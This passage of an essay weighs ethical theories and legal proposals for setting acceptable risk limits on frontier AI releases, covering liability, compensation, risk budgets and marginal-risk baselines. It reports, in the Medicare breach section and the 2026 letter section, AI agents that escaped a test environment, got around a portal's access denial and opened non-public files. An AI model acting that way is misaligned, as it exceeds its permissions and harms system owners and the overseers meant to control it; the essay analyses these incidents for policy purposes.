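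The essay's strongest point is that a small group should not gamble with everyone's future. This would be just as true if the group were contractualists. The essay proposes that AI systems follow "Eigenism", which gives more weight to the wellbeing of those one is more closely connected to. This may be closer to common sense, but the public has not chosen it, so the proposal faces a similar objection.

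### Attempts in 2026 to move the decision outside companies

On 28 July 2026, employees of frontier AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier", a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that senior executives signed it. Willison (2026) reports 1,324 signatories a few days later, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

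A week before the letter, OpenAI had revealed that its agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked at least two outside companies. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Altman later said development might have to slow down to give society time to adapt. But Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that the letter asks for ways to coordinate a future slowdown, not for an immediate one. The letter also doesn't specify who would decide when to use them.

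In September, lawmakers behind three state laws on frontier AI urged the companies to agree on a pacing framework until progress on safety had overtaken progress on capabilities. In a letter on the New York State Assembly's website (2026), they call coordinated pacing probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe. Such an agreement could stop the boldest company from setting the level of risk for everyone. But the companies would still choose the terms, so people outside them would have no more say than before.

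A law that let the government block risky training or releases would go further, and it would give voters some control over a decision that companies now make alone. Leading companies might shape the rules to suit themselves if they helped to draft the law, but a government veto would limit them too. People in other countries would still depend on the US government to protect them, unless it agreed on limits with their governments.

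People who never bought the product might also ask a court to block it, an option that neither the market nor a company's safety framework gives them. But if they won, they would have refused the risk on everyone's behalf, including users who wanted the benefits. In the example release, blocking the model would mean 90 more expected deaths if p were zero, and nobody would have asked the people exposed to that risk either. The company would be creating a new danger, though, while the people suing would be keeping things as they are. This difference is a good reason to require permission for a release before requiring it for a delay. It is a weaker reason to exempt a permanent ban, which would need the same public backing as the risk it prevents.

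## Who should bear the risk that remains

Even a release the public has approved can harm people who never use the model. Most of the theories would make the developer pay for that harm or for preventing it, though for different reasons. Money is a reasonable remedy for stolen data or a hospital's repair bill, but it cannot make up for a death, and a large enough disaster would bankrupt any developer. People exposed to the worst harms therefore need protection before the release.

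### Who prevents the harm and who pays for it

In *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, Hansson imagines a gas leak in a chemical factory. The only qualified repairman could fix it at once, but he would have a 90% chance of dying in an explosion. Venting the gas instead would give each of 10,000 neighbours a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying. An aggregator would send in the repairman, because 0.9 expected deaths are better than ten. An ex ante contractualist would vent the gas, because the repairman's risk is 900 times as large as any neighbour's. Hansson thinks it can be rational to spare the repairman, since sending him in might be unfair and infringe his rights.

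A company planning a release has more choices than the factory, because it can pay for precautions in advance or compensate people afterwards. An aggregator would assign prevention to whoever can do it most cheaply and the remaining loss to whoever can most easily bear it. In the example release, the hospitals and water systems may be best able to repair their own software, but they don't have to be the ones who pay for it. A large company, an insurer or a billion users together could bear a loss that would ruin one family.

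At $10 million per statistical life, the ten expected deaths from an attack cost $100 million a year, or $100 for each exposed non-user. The 100 lives saved are worth $1 billion, or $1 for each user. A charge of 10 cents per user would therefore cover the expected loss from an attack.

Someone who wants to protect the worst-off person would keep the risk away from patients in poor hospitals even if this cost the company far more than $100 million, unless covering that cost made the model too expensive for ill people who were even worse off. Maximin over outcomes gives little guidance here, because no payment changes the worst outcome, in which everyone dies. A contractualist would start with the exposed non-users, whose complaint is 100 times as strong as a user's, and ask what would answer that complaint.

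### A fair exchange of risks

One answer is Hansson's requirement of an equitable system that benefits the people exposed. He reaches it by correcting a series of simpler rules:

1. A risk is acceptable if a greater benefit outweighs it. This lets a company endanger one person for another's gain.
2. The greater benefit must go to the person exposed. This would stop nearly all traffic, since a stranger's drive does nothing for the people it endangers.
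3. People may also impose the same risk on one another, as drivers do, if each gains from the arrangement. This still rules out exchanges of different risks.
4. People may exchange different risks within a social system that benefits each of them. Someone might live near a factory whose product they never use, but buy a product from another factory that endangers somebody else.
5. The system must also be equitable. Otherwise a protected upper class could leave all the dangerous work to a lower class that was only slightly better off than it would be outside society.

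The example release could meet this condition if the company gave the exposed people a benefit of their own, such as a diagnostic service based on the model for the vulnerable hospitals. If the service saved more than ten lives a year among the million, the release would make them safer on balance. At 10.1 lives a year, their average net gain would equal a user's.

It is less clear that equal net gains would be equitable, because the non-users would still take a much larger gamble. Hansson calls his rule preliminary and says it needs to be more specific. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on risk adds that such a system might have to remove or compensate for inequalities caused by disease and disability. That would help the patients in the example, who depend on a vulnerable hospital because they are ill.

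### What the victims are owed

The company could also offer money. Endörfer asks what we owe Jeb, an Amish farmer who never flies and loses an arm when debris falls from a passing plane. Ten million people live under the flight paths, and each has a one in a million chance of such an injury in their lifetime, so about ten of them will be injured.

Suppose that $500,000 would leave a victim no worse off than before. One principle pays this sum to everyone who is injured. Another pays 50 cents in advance to everyone at risk and nothing afterwards. Both cost $5 million on average, and before anyone is hurt, both are worth 50 cents to each person. An ex ante contractualist therefore cannot explain why Jeb may insist on the first principle, and if the advance payment rose to a dollar, everyone would have a reason to prefer the second. Endörfer thinks it would be callous to tell a man who has lost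 his arm that he already received his 50 cents.

One reply is that we have a separate duty to help people in serious trouble. Endörfer answers that if this duty covers only a trip to hospital, Jeb is still far worse off than he needed to be. If it extends to $500,000, ex post contractualists can rely on it too, and flying becomes acceptable on their view. The ex ante view would then lose its main advantage, that it forbids less.

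Another reply is that people dislike risk and would rather be insured. Endörfer says that a large enough advance payment, perhaps $10,000, would persuade them to give up the insurance. Such payments would usually cost far more in total than insurance, but contractualism does not allow adding up costs to different people, and each contributor's share could be small. A defender of the ex ante view might add that people could spend an advance payment on insurance. That makes the view less callous, but only if someone sells the insurance and people understand they need it.

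The same reasoning would let the company in the example answer the ex ante objection by paying people for the risk. Suppose p is zero and the company pays each exposed non-user $100 a year. If $100 compensates for the added risk, nobody has a complaint, and a release that an ex ante contractualist had forbidden becomes acceptable. If an attack then killed 1,000 people, the company would owe their families nothing more.

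Ex post contractualists would insist on paying the victims. Endörfer argues that this makes their view much less restrictive than its critics suppose, because an activity that is sure to injure someone can still go ahead if the victims are fully compensated. But he does not think compensation would justify aiming a gun with five bullets in its six chambers at a stranger's legs and pulling the trigger, because people can object to being treated this way even if the money makes up for the injury. Those who would have to pay can also object if compensation is too expensive.

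No amount of money can compensate a person for their own death. When compensation is impossible, Endörfer lets the number of people affected decide between equally serious harms, as with the speeding ambulances. By this test the example release is acceptable when p is zero, since it is expected to kill ten people and save 100. If the users gained only convenience and someone was almost certain to die, he would forbid the release. He admits this is demanding and suggests that perhaps we should not route flights over people's homes.

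### The breach of an Australian health portal

A breach in Australia gives some idea of who bears the risk in practice. According to TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'*, OpenAI's researchers tested an agent's abilities in June 2026 by asking it to research public spending on medicines. When a statistics portal run by Medicare, the country's public health insurer, denied it some information, the agent got around the restriction, opened non-public files and wrote files to an internal server.

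The damage was small. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records, and told Information Age that the information it accessed included aggregate health statistics and internal file names (*OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*). But the Australian government had to set up a taskforce, begin a forensic investigation and arrange to move the portal's data to a safer system. The public, who had no part in OpenAI's test, had to rely on their government for this work.

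Australia also learned of the breach late. OpenAI discovered it on 11 August and reported it on 10 September, 84 days after the breach, by emailing a public mailbox. The government's own systems had not detected it, and Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that investigators would examine why. According to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*, OpenAI and Anthropic later told the Australian parliament that they would welcome a legal duty to report such breaches, and acknowledged that notification was currently at their discretion. Without such a duty, a victim may not know that it has a weakness to repair or a claim to make.

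Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained that the agent "didn't accept 'no' for an answer". Paying for the clean-up would not fully address his complaint, for much the same reason that payment does not excuse the man with the gun. The comparison is imperfect because OpenAI did not intend the breach, but a company would have a much weaker excuse if it kept running agents it knew might break into other people's systems.

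Australia now plans to require reporting and to create a regulator that can impose significant penalties. The government expects to introduce its AI legislation in 2027. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports that a government review also suggested a criminal offence for developers that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent a model's harmful conduct. The police had received no formal report of a crime and had not opened a criminal investigation. Penalties would give developers a reason to be careful, but a private hospital would still need a way to recover its own losses.

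The breach happened during an internal test, so a rule that applied only when a company released a model would have missed it.

### Liability when the developer was careful

Most legal systems make people pay for harm they cause through negligence, meaning a lack of reasonable care. The company in the example has put every available safeguard in place. If a court agreed that this was reasonable care, the company would owe nothing after an attack, and the victims would bear the whole loss. A negligence claim might still succeed if the court thought the company should have waited for the hospitals to repair their software. Under strict liability, a developer pays for harm even if it was careful, so strict liability is the better way to move the remaining risk from the victims to the developer.

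Members of the US Congress have proposed several versions of AI liability:

- The AI LEAD Act of 2025 would let people sue developers for defective design and failure to warn, and in some cases under strict liability. Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025) says deployers could be liable for misuse or unauthorised changes, but could seek dismissal if the developer was available and solvent. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Section by Section AI LEAD Act* defines deployers broadly enough to include someone who uses a model for personal purposes.
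- Senator Marsha Blackburn's draft of March 2026 also includes strict liability. If a developer and a deployer both contributed to a harm, they would be jointly and severally liable, so a victim could recover the full amount from either. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability, Section 230* (2026) adds that contracts could not unreasonably limit liability.
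- The AI Agent Accountability Act, announced in October 2026, would make developers criminally and civilly liable for failing to use reasonable safeguards when they knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack. In MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, one sponsor, Josh Hawley, gives the example of an agent that crashes a hospital emergency room.
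- Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, according to Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*.

For the example release, the AI Agent Accountability Act's test of reasonable safeguards would probably leave the risk with the non-users. Strict liability would help them more, but it might not be enough. Product liability usually requires a defect, and the company could argue that a model with every known safeguard was not defective, or that the criminal caused the deaths. A law meant to protect the exposed million would have to address both defences.

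### Shields and caps

Other bills would reduce developers' liability. The Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026) would shield a developer from liability for "critical harms" if it published a safety protocol and a transparency report and did not cause the harms intentionally or recklessly. The bill would also treat a developer as having met the publication requirements if the developer agreed to follow the EU's safety rules or made a suitable agreement with a federal agency. Tolomia (2026) reports in *OpenAI is backing a state bill to shield AI companies from lawsuits* that OpenAI backed the bill.

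The best argument for shielding developers from liability is that they receive only part of the benefit of their models. Suppose the company in the example expected to earn $50 million from the release but to pay $100 million in damages. It would withhold a model that saves 90 lives on balance. An aggregator might therefore limit liability to keep useful models available.

A liability shield may help keep a model available, but it leaves victims to bear their own losses. A subsidy to the developer, or a charge on users, could keep the model available and still compensate the people it harmed. A shield limited to the most serious harms is also poorly targeted, because a company might owe damages for one death caused by ordinary carelessness but nothing for a thousand deaths caused the same way.

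Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act is narrower. According to PYMNTS, developers could claim immunity only when licensed professionals use their products, and only if they had first published a model card and key design specifications. A doctor who understands a tool's limits may be well placed to prevent mistakes, so an aggregator has some reason to hold the doctor responsible. That reasoning doesn't extend to a hospital attacked by a stranger using a model, since the hospital's doctors may never have used it.

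By July 2026 Illinois had enacted a different bill, SB 315, which Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes as a safety and transparency law that requires independent audits. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports that Senate negotiators want to override state AI laws and impose a duty of care on AI companies. If the duty required only reasonable care, most residual risk would stay with the people exposed to it.

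### When the developer cannot pay

An attack that killed 1,000 people would cause a loss of $10 billion at the usual value of a statistical life. If the company had only $2 billion and the yearly chance of an attack were 1%, it would expect to pay $20 million a year in damages, although the expected harm would be $100 million. It would have no financial reason to spend $50 million a year on a safeguard that removed the danger. If the attack happened, the company would go bankrupt and the families would receive a fifth of what it owed them.

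A government could require developers to insure themselves before a release. Premiums to cover the full loss would be at least $100 million a year, and the insurer could charge less for safer models. But a single flaw can affect many hospitals at once, so these losses are harder to spread than losses from house fires. Insurers seem reluctant to take on the risk. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, mention insurers' requests to exclude AI risks from their policies, and urge governments to settle these requests quickly. They also recommend that government contracts require frontier AI companies to have insurance that explicitly covers AI-related risks. This rule would apply only to companies that wanted government contracts.

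A compensation fund could spread the loss across the whole industry. American nuclear law requires operators to carry insurance and to contribute to a shared pool after a serious accident, and it limits their total liability. A similar arrangement for AI could pay victims even if the developer responsible went bankrupt. But careful companies would pay for careless ones unless contributions depended on the risk each company posed. If the pool ran out, taxpayers would have to cover the rest or the victims would go unpaid.

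A fund could also help when nobody can tell who the victims are. In one of Hansson's examples, a chemical raises the rate of leukaemia among 1,000 people from 1% to 1.5%. The chemical causes about five of the fifteen cases, but no test can show which five. A hospital attack might create the same problem. Suppose 2,500 patients died during an attack and 1,500 of them would have died anyway. The chance that the attack caused any given death would be 40%, so no family could show that the attack was more likely than not to have caused their relative's death. A fund could pay every family 40% of the full amount, which would cost the same as compensating the 1,000 actual victims in full.

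### Giving defenders access first

Developers can also reduce the risk by choosing who gets access to a model's most dangerous abilities. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes how Anthropic divided access, much as it had with version 5.1. Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Fable is available to the public and has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology, while organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos.

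Approved organisations can use Mythos to find weaknesses in software before criminals do, and anyone who uses the repaired software benefits. But Anthropic released Mythos and Fable on the same day, so offering two versions does not by itself give defenders extra time. Offering two versions works only while Fable's safeguards hold and no comparable model is available without them. Anthropic had earlier limited a Mythos-class model to a few organisations for less than three months, which gave defenders more of a head start.

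People are left out if their hospital has no security team to apply for access or install the repairs. Even capable defenders may have to hurry. Information Age reports that in October 2026 Australia took down and urgently patched several government websites after researchers used AI to find flaws in a popular programming language. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the country's cyber-intelligence agency, tells organisations with online services to consider that AI agents might exploit weaknesses quickly and on a large scale. The advice is sensible because some systems can be repaired only by the organisations that run them, but a poor hospital may be unable to afford the work.

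Restricted release can make things worse for those left out. Suppose early access protects 900,000 of the exposed non-users in the example, and criminals then turn to the remaining hospitals. If the attack still has a 1% chance of killing 1,000 people, the risk to each of the other 100,000 non-users rises tenfold to 1 in 10,000, which is HSE's limit for a member of the public, and the expected number of deaths does not change. If the attack instead killed only 100 people, because there were fewer to reach, their risk would stay the same and nine of the ten expected deaths would be avoided. A developer would need to know which of these outcomes was more likely before relying on restricted release.

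### A loss too large to compensate

None of these payments would work after human extinction, because nobody would be left to pay or receive them. Valued in the usual way, the loss would be $80 quadrillion, hundreds of times what the world produces in a year. Liability for extinction gives a company no extra reason to be careful, because extinction would destroy the company too.

A government could charge for the risk in advance. Once the attack risk is gone, the aggregator's limit on p is 1.25 in 100 million. At that limit, the charge would be $1 billion a year, or 12.5 cents for each person alive. An ex ante contractualist might have to accept 12.5 cents as adequate compensation for a share in the risk of extinction, which is even harder to defend than giving Jeb 50 cents. The charge would also depend on an estimate of p.

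The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed that courts award punitive damages when a smaller accident shows that a developer risked a much larger one it could never have paid for. The Medicare breach might qualify, since Albanese thought its direct effects were minor but warned that similar incidents elsewhere could be more serious. Courts would still have to guess how much worse the accident could have been. The threat of damages would also come too late if the first serious accident were the catastrophe.

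### Protecting the exposed million

The most useful remedy for the attack is probably to make the company pay for repairs before the release. If keeping the hospitals and water systems secure cost $50 million a year, or 5 cents per user, all the theories would favour paying for it. The work would cost less than the expected harm, protect people who may be badly off and remove the non-users' complaint.

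The theories disagree if the security repairs cost $500 million a year. An aggregator would not spend that much to prevent $100 million of expected harm, and would instead release the model and insure against an attack. Someone who gave priority to the worst off would pay for the repairs if those paying remained better off than the patients. An ex ante contractualist could accept either the repairs or a yearly payment of $100 to each non-user, which would cost a fifth as much in total.

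Endörfer's objection to advance payments is strongest here, because the cheaper option would leave 1,000 families with almost nothing after an attack. Each user would still gain 50 cents a year after paying for the repairs, so the company could protect the non-users without making the users worse off. If it chose not to, it should at least have to insure the full loss and pay the families without asking them to prove that it was careless.

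## Do the theories yield a definite threshold?

Most of the theories give a definite limit for the example release, but only after someone supplies a fact or makes a choice that the theory leaves open. The table shows each view's verdict if p, the added chance of a global catastrophe, is zero. It also shows the highest p each view would allow once the hospitals and water systems have repaired their software and an attack is no longer possible.

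| View | Verdict if p is zero | Highest acceptable p once the attack risk is gone | Assumption behind the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggregation, people alive now | release | 1.25 in 100 million | every expected death counts the same |
| Aggregation, including future people | release | 1 in a million billion | 10¹⁷ future people count fully |
| Prioritarianism | release, if the exposed non-users' weight is below 10 | 1.25 in 100 million | users are as well off as nearly everyone else |
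| Maximin over outcomes | withhold | zero | withholding carries no risk of the same catastrophe |
| Maximin over persons | release if the worst-off person is an ill user, withhold if it is an exposed patient | 1 in 10 million for the user, zero for the patient | a person's chance of dying this year measures how badly off they are |
| Ex ante contractualism | withhold | 5 in 100 million | endangering people is no worse than failing to save them |
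| Ex ante partial aggregation | withhold, if 100 to 1 is too large a ratio | 1.25 in 100 million | complaints in a ratio of 7 to 1 are close enough to add |
| Ex post contractualism, discounted | release | 1 in 2 | only the strongest complaint on each side matters |
| Ex post contractualism, full weight | withhold, if numbers break ties | zero | a possible death counts as much as a certain one |
| HSE's limits, extended to AI | withhold | 1.2 in a trillion | larger accidents must be proportionally rarer |

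The limits range from zero to one half. Even without the limits of zero and one half, the highest is 100 million times the lowest.

### Missing facts, open parameters and unclear ideas

An aggregator can calculate a limit with simple arithmetic, but nobody knows whether a given model is above or below it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* discusses what to do when the evidence supports only a range of probabilities. Suppose experts agree that p is between 1 in a billion and 1 in a million. The expected deaths from a catastrophe are then between 8 and 8,000, compared with 100 lives saved. On one view, it is indeterminate whether the company should release the model. On a more permissive view, the company may either release or withhold it, because each option is better at some probability in the range. Rules that express an aversion to unknown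 probabilities do give a definite answer, which here would normally be to withhold the model.

Better evidence would narrow the range, but it may be slow to arrive. As Jackson and colleagues explain in their paper on risk modelling, the methods used for nuclear power assume that engineers can list in advance most of the ways a system might fail. Nobody has such a list for a general-purpose model.

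Evidence cannot settle how much weight to give future people, or how much priority to give the worse off. If the users in the example were badly off and their lives counted double, a prioritarian's limit would rise from 1.25 to 2.2 in 100 million. Regulators have to make similar choices. Koessler and colleagues report that the Dutch nuclear industry limits the yearly probability of an accident with 10 × N deaths to

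10⁻⁵ ÷ N²

For an event that killed 8 billion people, this gives a limit of about 1.6 × 10⁻²³. Dividing by N instead of N² would make the limit 800 million times higher. Using N² reflects a strong aversion to large accidents, but a regulator could as easily have chosen a weaker one.

The same problem arises in applying an absolute prohibition on killing to risky acts. One method described in the encyclopedia caps the value of saving lives, and the threshold then depends entirely on the values someone chooses for saving and killing. If saving any number of lives is worth at most 100 and killing an innocent person counts as −1,000, it is never right to kill someone for certain, but it can be right to run up to a 10% risk of doing so.

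A deeper difficulty for contractualism is that people can disagree about what its central idea means. Two contractualists may agree on every fact about the example and still reach opposite verdicts, because one judges complaints ex ante and the other ex post. Anyone who dislikes the limit can revise their view of what is reasonable, so the limit may partly reflect what they already thought about the release. Maximin over persons has the same weakness, since its verdict depends on what makes someone the worst off.

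Aggregation comes closer to yielding a definite threshold. Its central idea is fairly clear, and an aggregator can publish the weights they used so that others can redo the sum. Prioritarianism shares this advantage but requires choosing an extra weight. Maximin over outcomes needs neither probabilities nor weights, but it gives a definite answer by forbidding almost everything. Limiting it to realistic threats makes the threshold vague again.

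### A limit for each release

Even an agreed limit would leave open what it applies to. Suppose everyone accepts a 2% chance of global catastrophe, which was Aaronson's Faust parameter, and regulators apply it to each release separately. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe after 35 releases is

1 − 0.98³⁵ ≈ 51%

Häggström warned that risk would accumulate across releases. If Altman may take a 2% risk with GPT-5, the same limit would presumably apply to its successors and to each new version of Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek.

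The calculation assumes that the risks are independent. If the danger depended on one unknown fact, such as whether models of this kind can escape human control at all, the risks would overlap and the total could stay close to 2%. But the safety of earlier models would be weak evidence that much more capable ones are safe.

The problem affects any rule with a cut-off. In *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, Huemer (2010) considers moral theories on which some wrongs outweigh any amount of ordinary benefit. Such a theory could forbid any act that might be wrong in this way, but that would rule out nearly everything. Forbidding only acts that are certain to be wrong would rule out almost nothing. If the theory instead sets a threshold, it may permit each of two acts but forbid doing both. Huemer thinks this violates the plausible principle that two rights don't make a wrong. For example,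 if two companies each release a model with a 1.5% risk, both meet the 2% limit, but the combined risk is about 3%.

In an example from Frank Jackson and Michael Smith, two skiers are each about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people, and a sniper can stop them only by shooting them. The sniper may kill a skier who intends the deaths but not one who is unaware of the danger, and cannot tell which these skiers are. A shot is therefore permitted only if the chance of killing an innocent person is below some limit. The chance that a given skier is innocent is just below this limit, but the chance that at least one of them is innocent is above it, so the sniper may kill them with two bullets but not with one. A limit on the risk from each release has a similar flaw, since two models might pass separately but fail if the company sold them as one product.

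Some philosophers reply that the limit should apply to the risk each person faces, as HSE's cap on individual risk does. This solves the skiers' case, because each skier faces only one shot, but it doesn't help when many acts endanger the same person. If 11 companies each exposed the same patients to a risk of 1 in 100,000, every company would be well below HSE's cap of 1 in 10,000, but the patients' total risk would be above it. Risks of global catastrophe add up in the same way, because they all fall on the same 8 billion people.

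An aggregator who uses no cut-off mostly avoids the problem. If two releases each do more good than harm, they also do more good than harm together, as long as they don't affect each other. But they often will. A second model may offer the same medical advice as the first and so save few additional lives, or criminals may combine the two models to do something that neither could do alone.

For an ex ante contractualist, judging many releases together can make the rule less strict. If an exposed non-user in the example used 100 other models that each reduced their risk by 1 in 10 million, their overall risk would be unchanged. With a few more such models, the whole series would leave them better off. A company could not assume this, because people who depend on poorly defended hospitals may also use fewer models.

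### Sharing out a total allowance

The obvious remedy is to limit the total risk. To keep the combined risk of 35 releases at 2%, the risk from each would have to stay below about 0.058%. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) proposes that a developer treat its risk tolerance as a budget and divide it among capabilities, with expert advice on their benefits. A company that wanted to improve its models' coding might accept more risk from cyberattacks and less from other dangers. *CENTRY* (2026) similarly divides one organisation's allowance among its datasets, hardware and models.

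Dividing an allowance between companies is harder, because no one has the authority to do it. Each method also creates its own incentives:

- Equal shares for each company would reward a firm for splitting itself in two.
- Equal shares for each release would encourage companies to bundle several models together and call them one.
- If companies could use the allowance in order of release, they would have another reason to race.
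- An auction would favour models that earn the most money, which may not be the ones that save the most lives. It would be especially hard on models that anyone can download for free.

An aggregator would give the allowance to the releases with the greatest benefit per unit of risk. If two models had the same p, but one would save 1,000 lives and the other 100, an aggregator would choose the first. A contractualist would also ask whether the same people kept bearing the risk. Either method would need a regulator that could compare every company's plans, and the regulator would probably need international powers.

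A yearly allowance would at least stop companies from gaining by dividing or bundling their releases. But a constant risk of 2% a year also produces a cumulative risk of 51% after 35 years. To keep the total below a fixed limit, the yearly allowance has to shrink. An allowance that started at 1% and halved each year would never add up to more than 2%. Companies would then have to make their models safer at least as fast as the allowance fell, or stop releasing them.

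### What to compare a release with

Measuring marginal risk creates a similar problem, because the result depends on the baseline. Alaga and Chen (2025), in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, contrast a world without modern AI with one that includes the most dangerous models already available. They find that developers choose between these baselines inconsistently. With the second baseline, every model can look safe while the total risk becomes unacceptable.

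Suppose a regulator allows a release to add no more than 0.01 percentage points to the yearly chance of a deadly attack, which is the ex ante contractualist's limit in the example. If each of 100 models adds 0.009 percentage points to the risk from those before it, they all pass, but the total is about 0.9%, close to the 1% that made the example release unacceptable to a contractualist.

*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found that at least six companies' safety frameworks referred to this kind of comparison. To justify the exceptions that Anthropic and OpenAI made for cases where a rival is less careful, a company would have to know what the rival's model can do and how well its safeguards work, which is difficult to know even about the company's own models. The total risk would also have to be the same however many people use unsafe models.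 That is unlikely for harms such as bad medical advice, which grow with the number of users.

Meta's 2025 framework treated a danger as critical only if the harm would not occur without "this particular model". If two companies released equally dangerous models on the same day, neither model would be necessary for the harm, so each company could say it had added no risk.

Williams and colleagues point out that an airline could hardly persuade a regulator to relax its safety rules because a competitor had killed more passengers. European transport regulators do compare new systems with existing ones, but they require a new system to be at least as safe as the best of them. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) also warns against comparing a new model with every model on the market, because some widely available models already lack adequate safeguards.

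The forum post *marginal risk is bs* compares AI developers to a careless laboratory with a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic. If it were the only such laboratory, it would add about 11 percentage points to the yearly risk. If nine others were equally careless, it would add only about four points, bringing the total to 70%. Its contribution looks smaller because the others are dangerous, even though its own behavior hasn't changed.

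The smaller figure is still right for an aggregator deciding whether to close that laboratory with no influence over the rest, but wrong for a regulator setting a rule for all ten. Contractualism tests general principles rather than single acts, so it suits the regulator's question better. An aggregator can get a similar result by asking which rule would have the best consequences if everyone followed it.

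A baseline without AI avoids this upward drift. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) uses one, estimating the risk without language models from past incidents and expert advice. But it notes that no such baseline applies to loss of control over AI. Such estimates will also become more speculative with time, because nobody can observe what cybercrime in 2030 would have been like without AI.

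The company also cannot be sure what would happen if it withheld its model. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a rival would then release one with the same benefits but twice the attack risk, and that the rival would otherwise release nothing. The exposed non-users would face an expected risk of 1 in 100,000 either way, so they would have no complaint against the release and an ex ante contractualist would now permit it. But if the chance of the rival releasing its model were only 10%, the non-users' complaint would be almost 90 times as strong as a user's, and the company would have to withhold the model.

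The verdict thus depends on a guess about someone else's behaviour, and the company has a strong incentive to guess that its rivals are reckless. A contractualist can reply that the non-users could reasonably object to the rival's release too, so the company may not take that release as given. This is a good reply for a rule that binds both companies, but it gives the non-users little protection if nothing can stop the rival.

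### What a range can rule out

An uncertain limit can still exclude some options, just as we can know that 150 mph is too fast to drive past a school without knowing exactly which speeds are safe. Every view in the table except discounted ex post contractualism would forbid the example release if p were above 1 in 10 million, even with no danger of an attack. A company that thought p was 1 in 10,000 would therefore not need to choose between those views. The exception does little to weaken this conclusion, because its limit of one half is so hard to defend.

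A level of risk that every view would allow is harder to find. At a p of 1 in a trillion, most views would allow the release once the attack risk was gone, and HSE's extended limit would barely allow it. An aggregator who counted future people would still refuse, because a 1-in-a-trillion risk to 10¹⁷ lives amounts to 100,000 expected deaths. Maximin over outcomes would also rule out the release.

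All these figures assume the example's modest benefits. For a far more useful model, the range of clearly unacceptable risks would start much higher.

The theories agree more when the company has more than two options. If p is zero and the company can cheaply repair the hospitals' software before the release without delaying it, every theory favours the repair. If the repairs would delay the release by a month, aggregation, ex ante contractualism and maximin over outcomes all favour waiting. Maximin over persons may not, if the worst-off person is an ill user who needs the model now. Discounted ex post contractualism favours an immediate release, because about eight users would almost certainly die during the delay.

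Even this limited agreement is fragile. The theories agreed on the one-month delay because it happened to cause few deaths. After about five weeks, the delay would have caused more deaths than the repairs would prevent, so an aggregator would stop waiting, but an ex ante contractualist would not.

### Fixing a number by procedure or convention

A community can also choose a threshold that no theory supplies. The encyclopedia mentions the complaint that any threshold for acceptable moral risk is arbitrary, since nobody can explain why it should be 0.1% rather than 0.2%. Speed limits and voting ages are arbitrary in the same way. If several limits are equally defensible, agreeing on one is better than letting each company choose its own.

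Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, note that nobody has published a single authoritative set of thresholds for frontier AI. They want numerical thresholds even when the estimates are uncertain, so that people can tell when a model is approaching one. Ziosi and colleagues cite proposals to involve the public, for example through panels that represent different groups. Koessler and colleagues think regulators should ideally set the limits, partly because regulators have better incentives than companies when harm falls on other people.

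Anterola and colleagues propose a convention for cyberattacks. Their lowest threshold is reached when a model can complete an entire 32-step simulated attack on a company's network. No model released before 2026 had done this. In tests reported that year, GPT-5.5 succeeded in two of ten attempts and Claude Mythos Preview in six. Anterola and colleagues prefer to set the threshold where models go from never succeeding to sometimes succeeding, rather than at a success rate such as 5%, because that point is easier to agree on and harder to dispute.

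Even this simple line needs further conventions. The rule has to fix how much computing power a model can use, because models succeed more often with more of it. It also has to fix the number of attempts, because two successes out of ten are compatible with a true success rate from about 3% to 56%. More importantly, the line is a threshold for capability, not risk. A regulator can use it to decide when to look more closely at a model, but Anterola and colleagues do not intend it as a test of whether a company may release one.

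Conventions work best when people roughly agree where the limit should be. Most people don't much mind whether a speed limit is 30 or 35 mph. The disagreement over whether p may be as high as 5 in 100 million or only 1 in a million billion is different, because it depends largely on whether future people count. A fair vote could settle what the law should be, and the losing side might have good reason to obey it, but the vote would not show that they were wrong about future people.

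### Uncertainty about which theory is right

A company or regulator may find several theories plausible. Suppose a decision-maker is 40% confident in aggregation, 35% in ex ante contractualism and 25% in maximin over outcomes, and that p is zero. Some philosophers think that what the decision-maker ought to do depends on the moral truth, not on this uncertainty. They may be right, but their view is little help to someone who does not know the moral truth.

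One simple method is to follow the theory the decision-maker finds most plausible. Here that is aggregation, so the company releases the model. But suppose the decision-maker divides aggregation into a version that counts future people and one that does not, with 20% confidence in each. Contractualism is now the most plausible theory, so the company must withhold the model, even though both versions of aggregation favour release. It is hard to see why dividing a theory in this way should change the decision.

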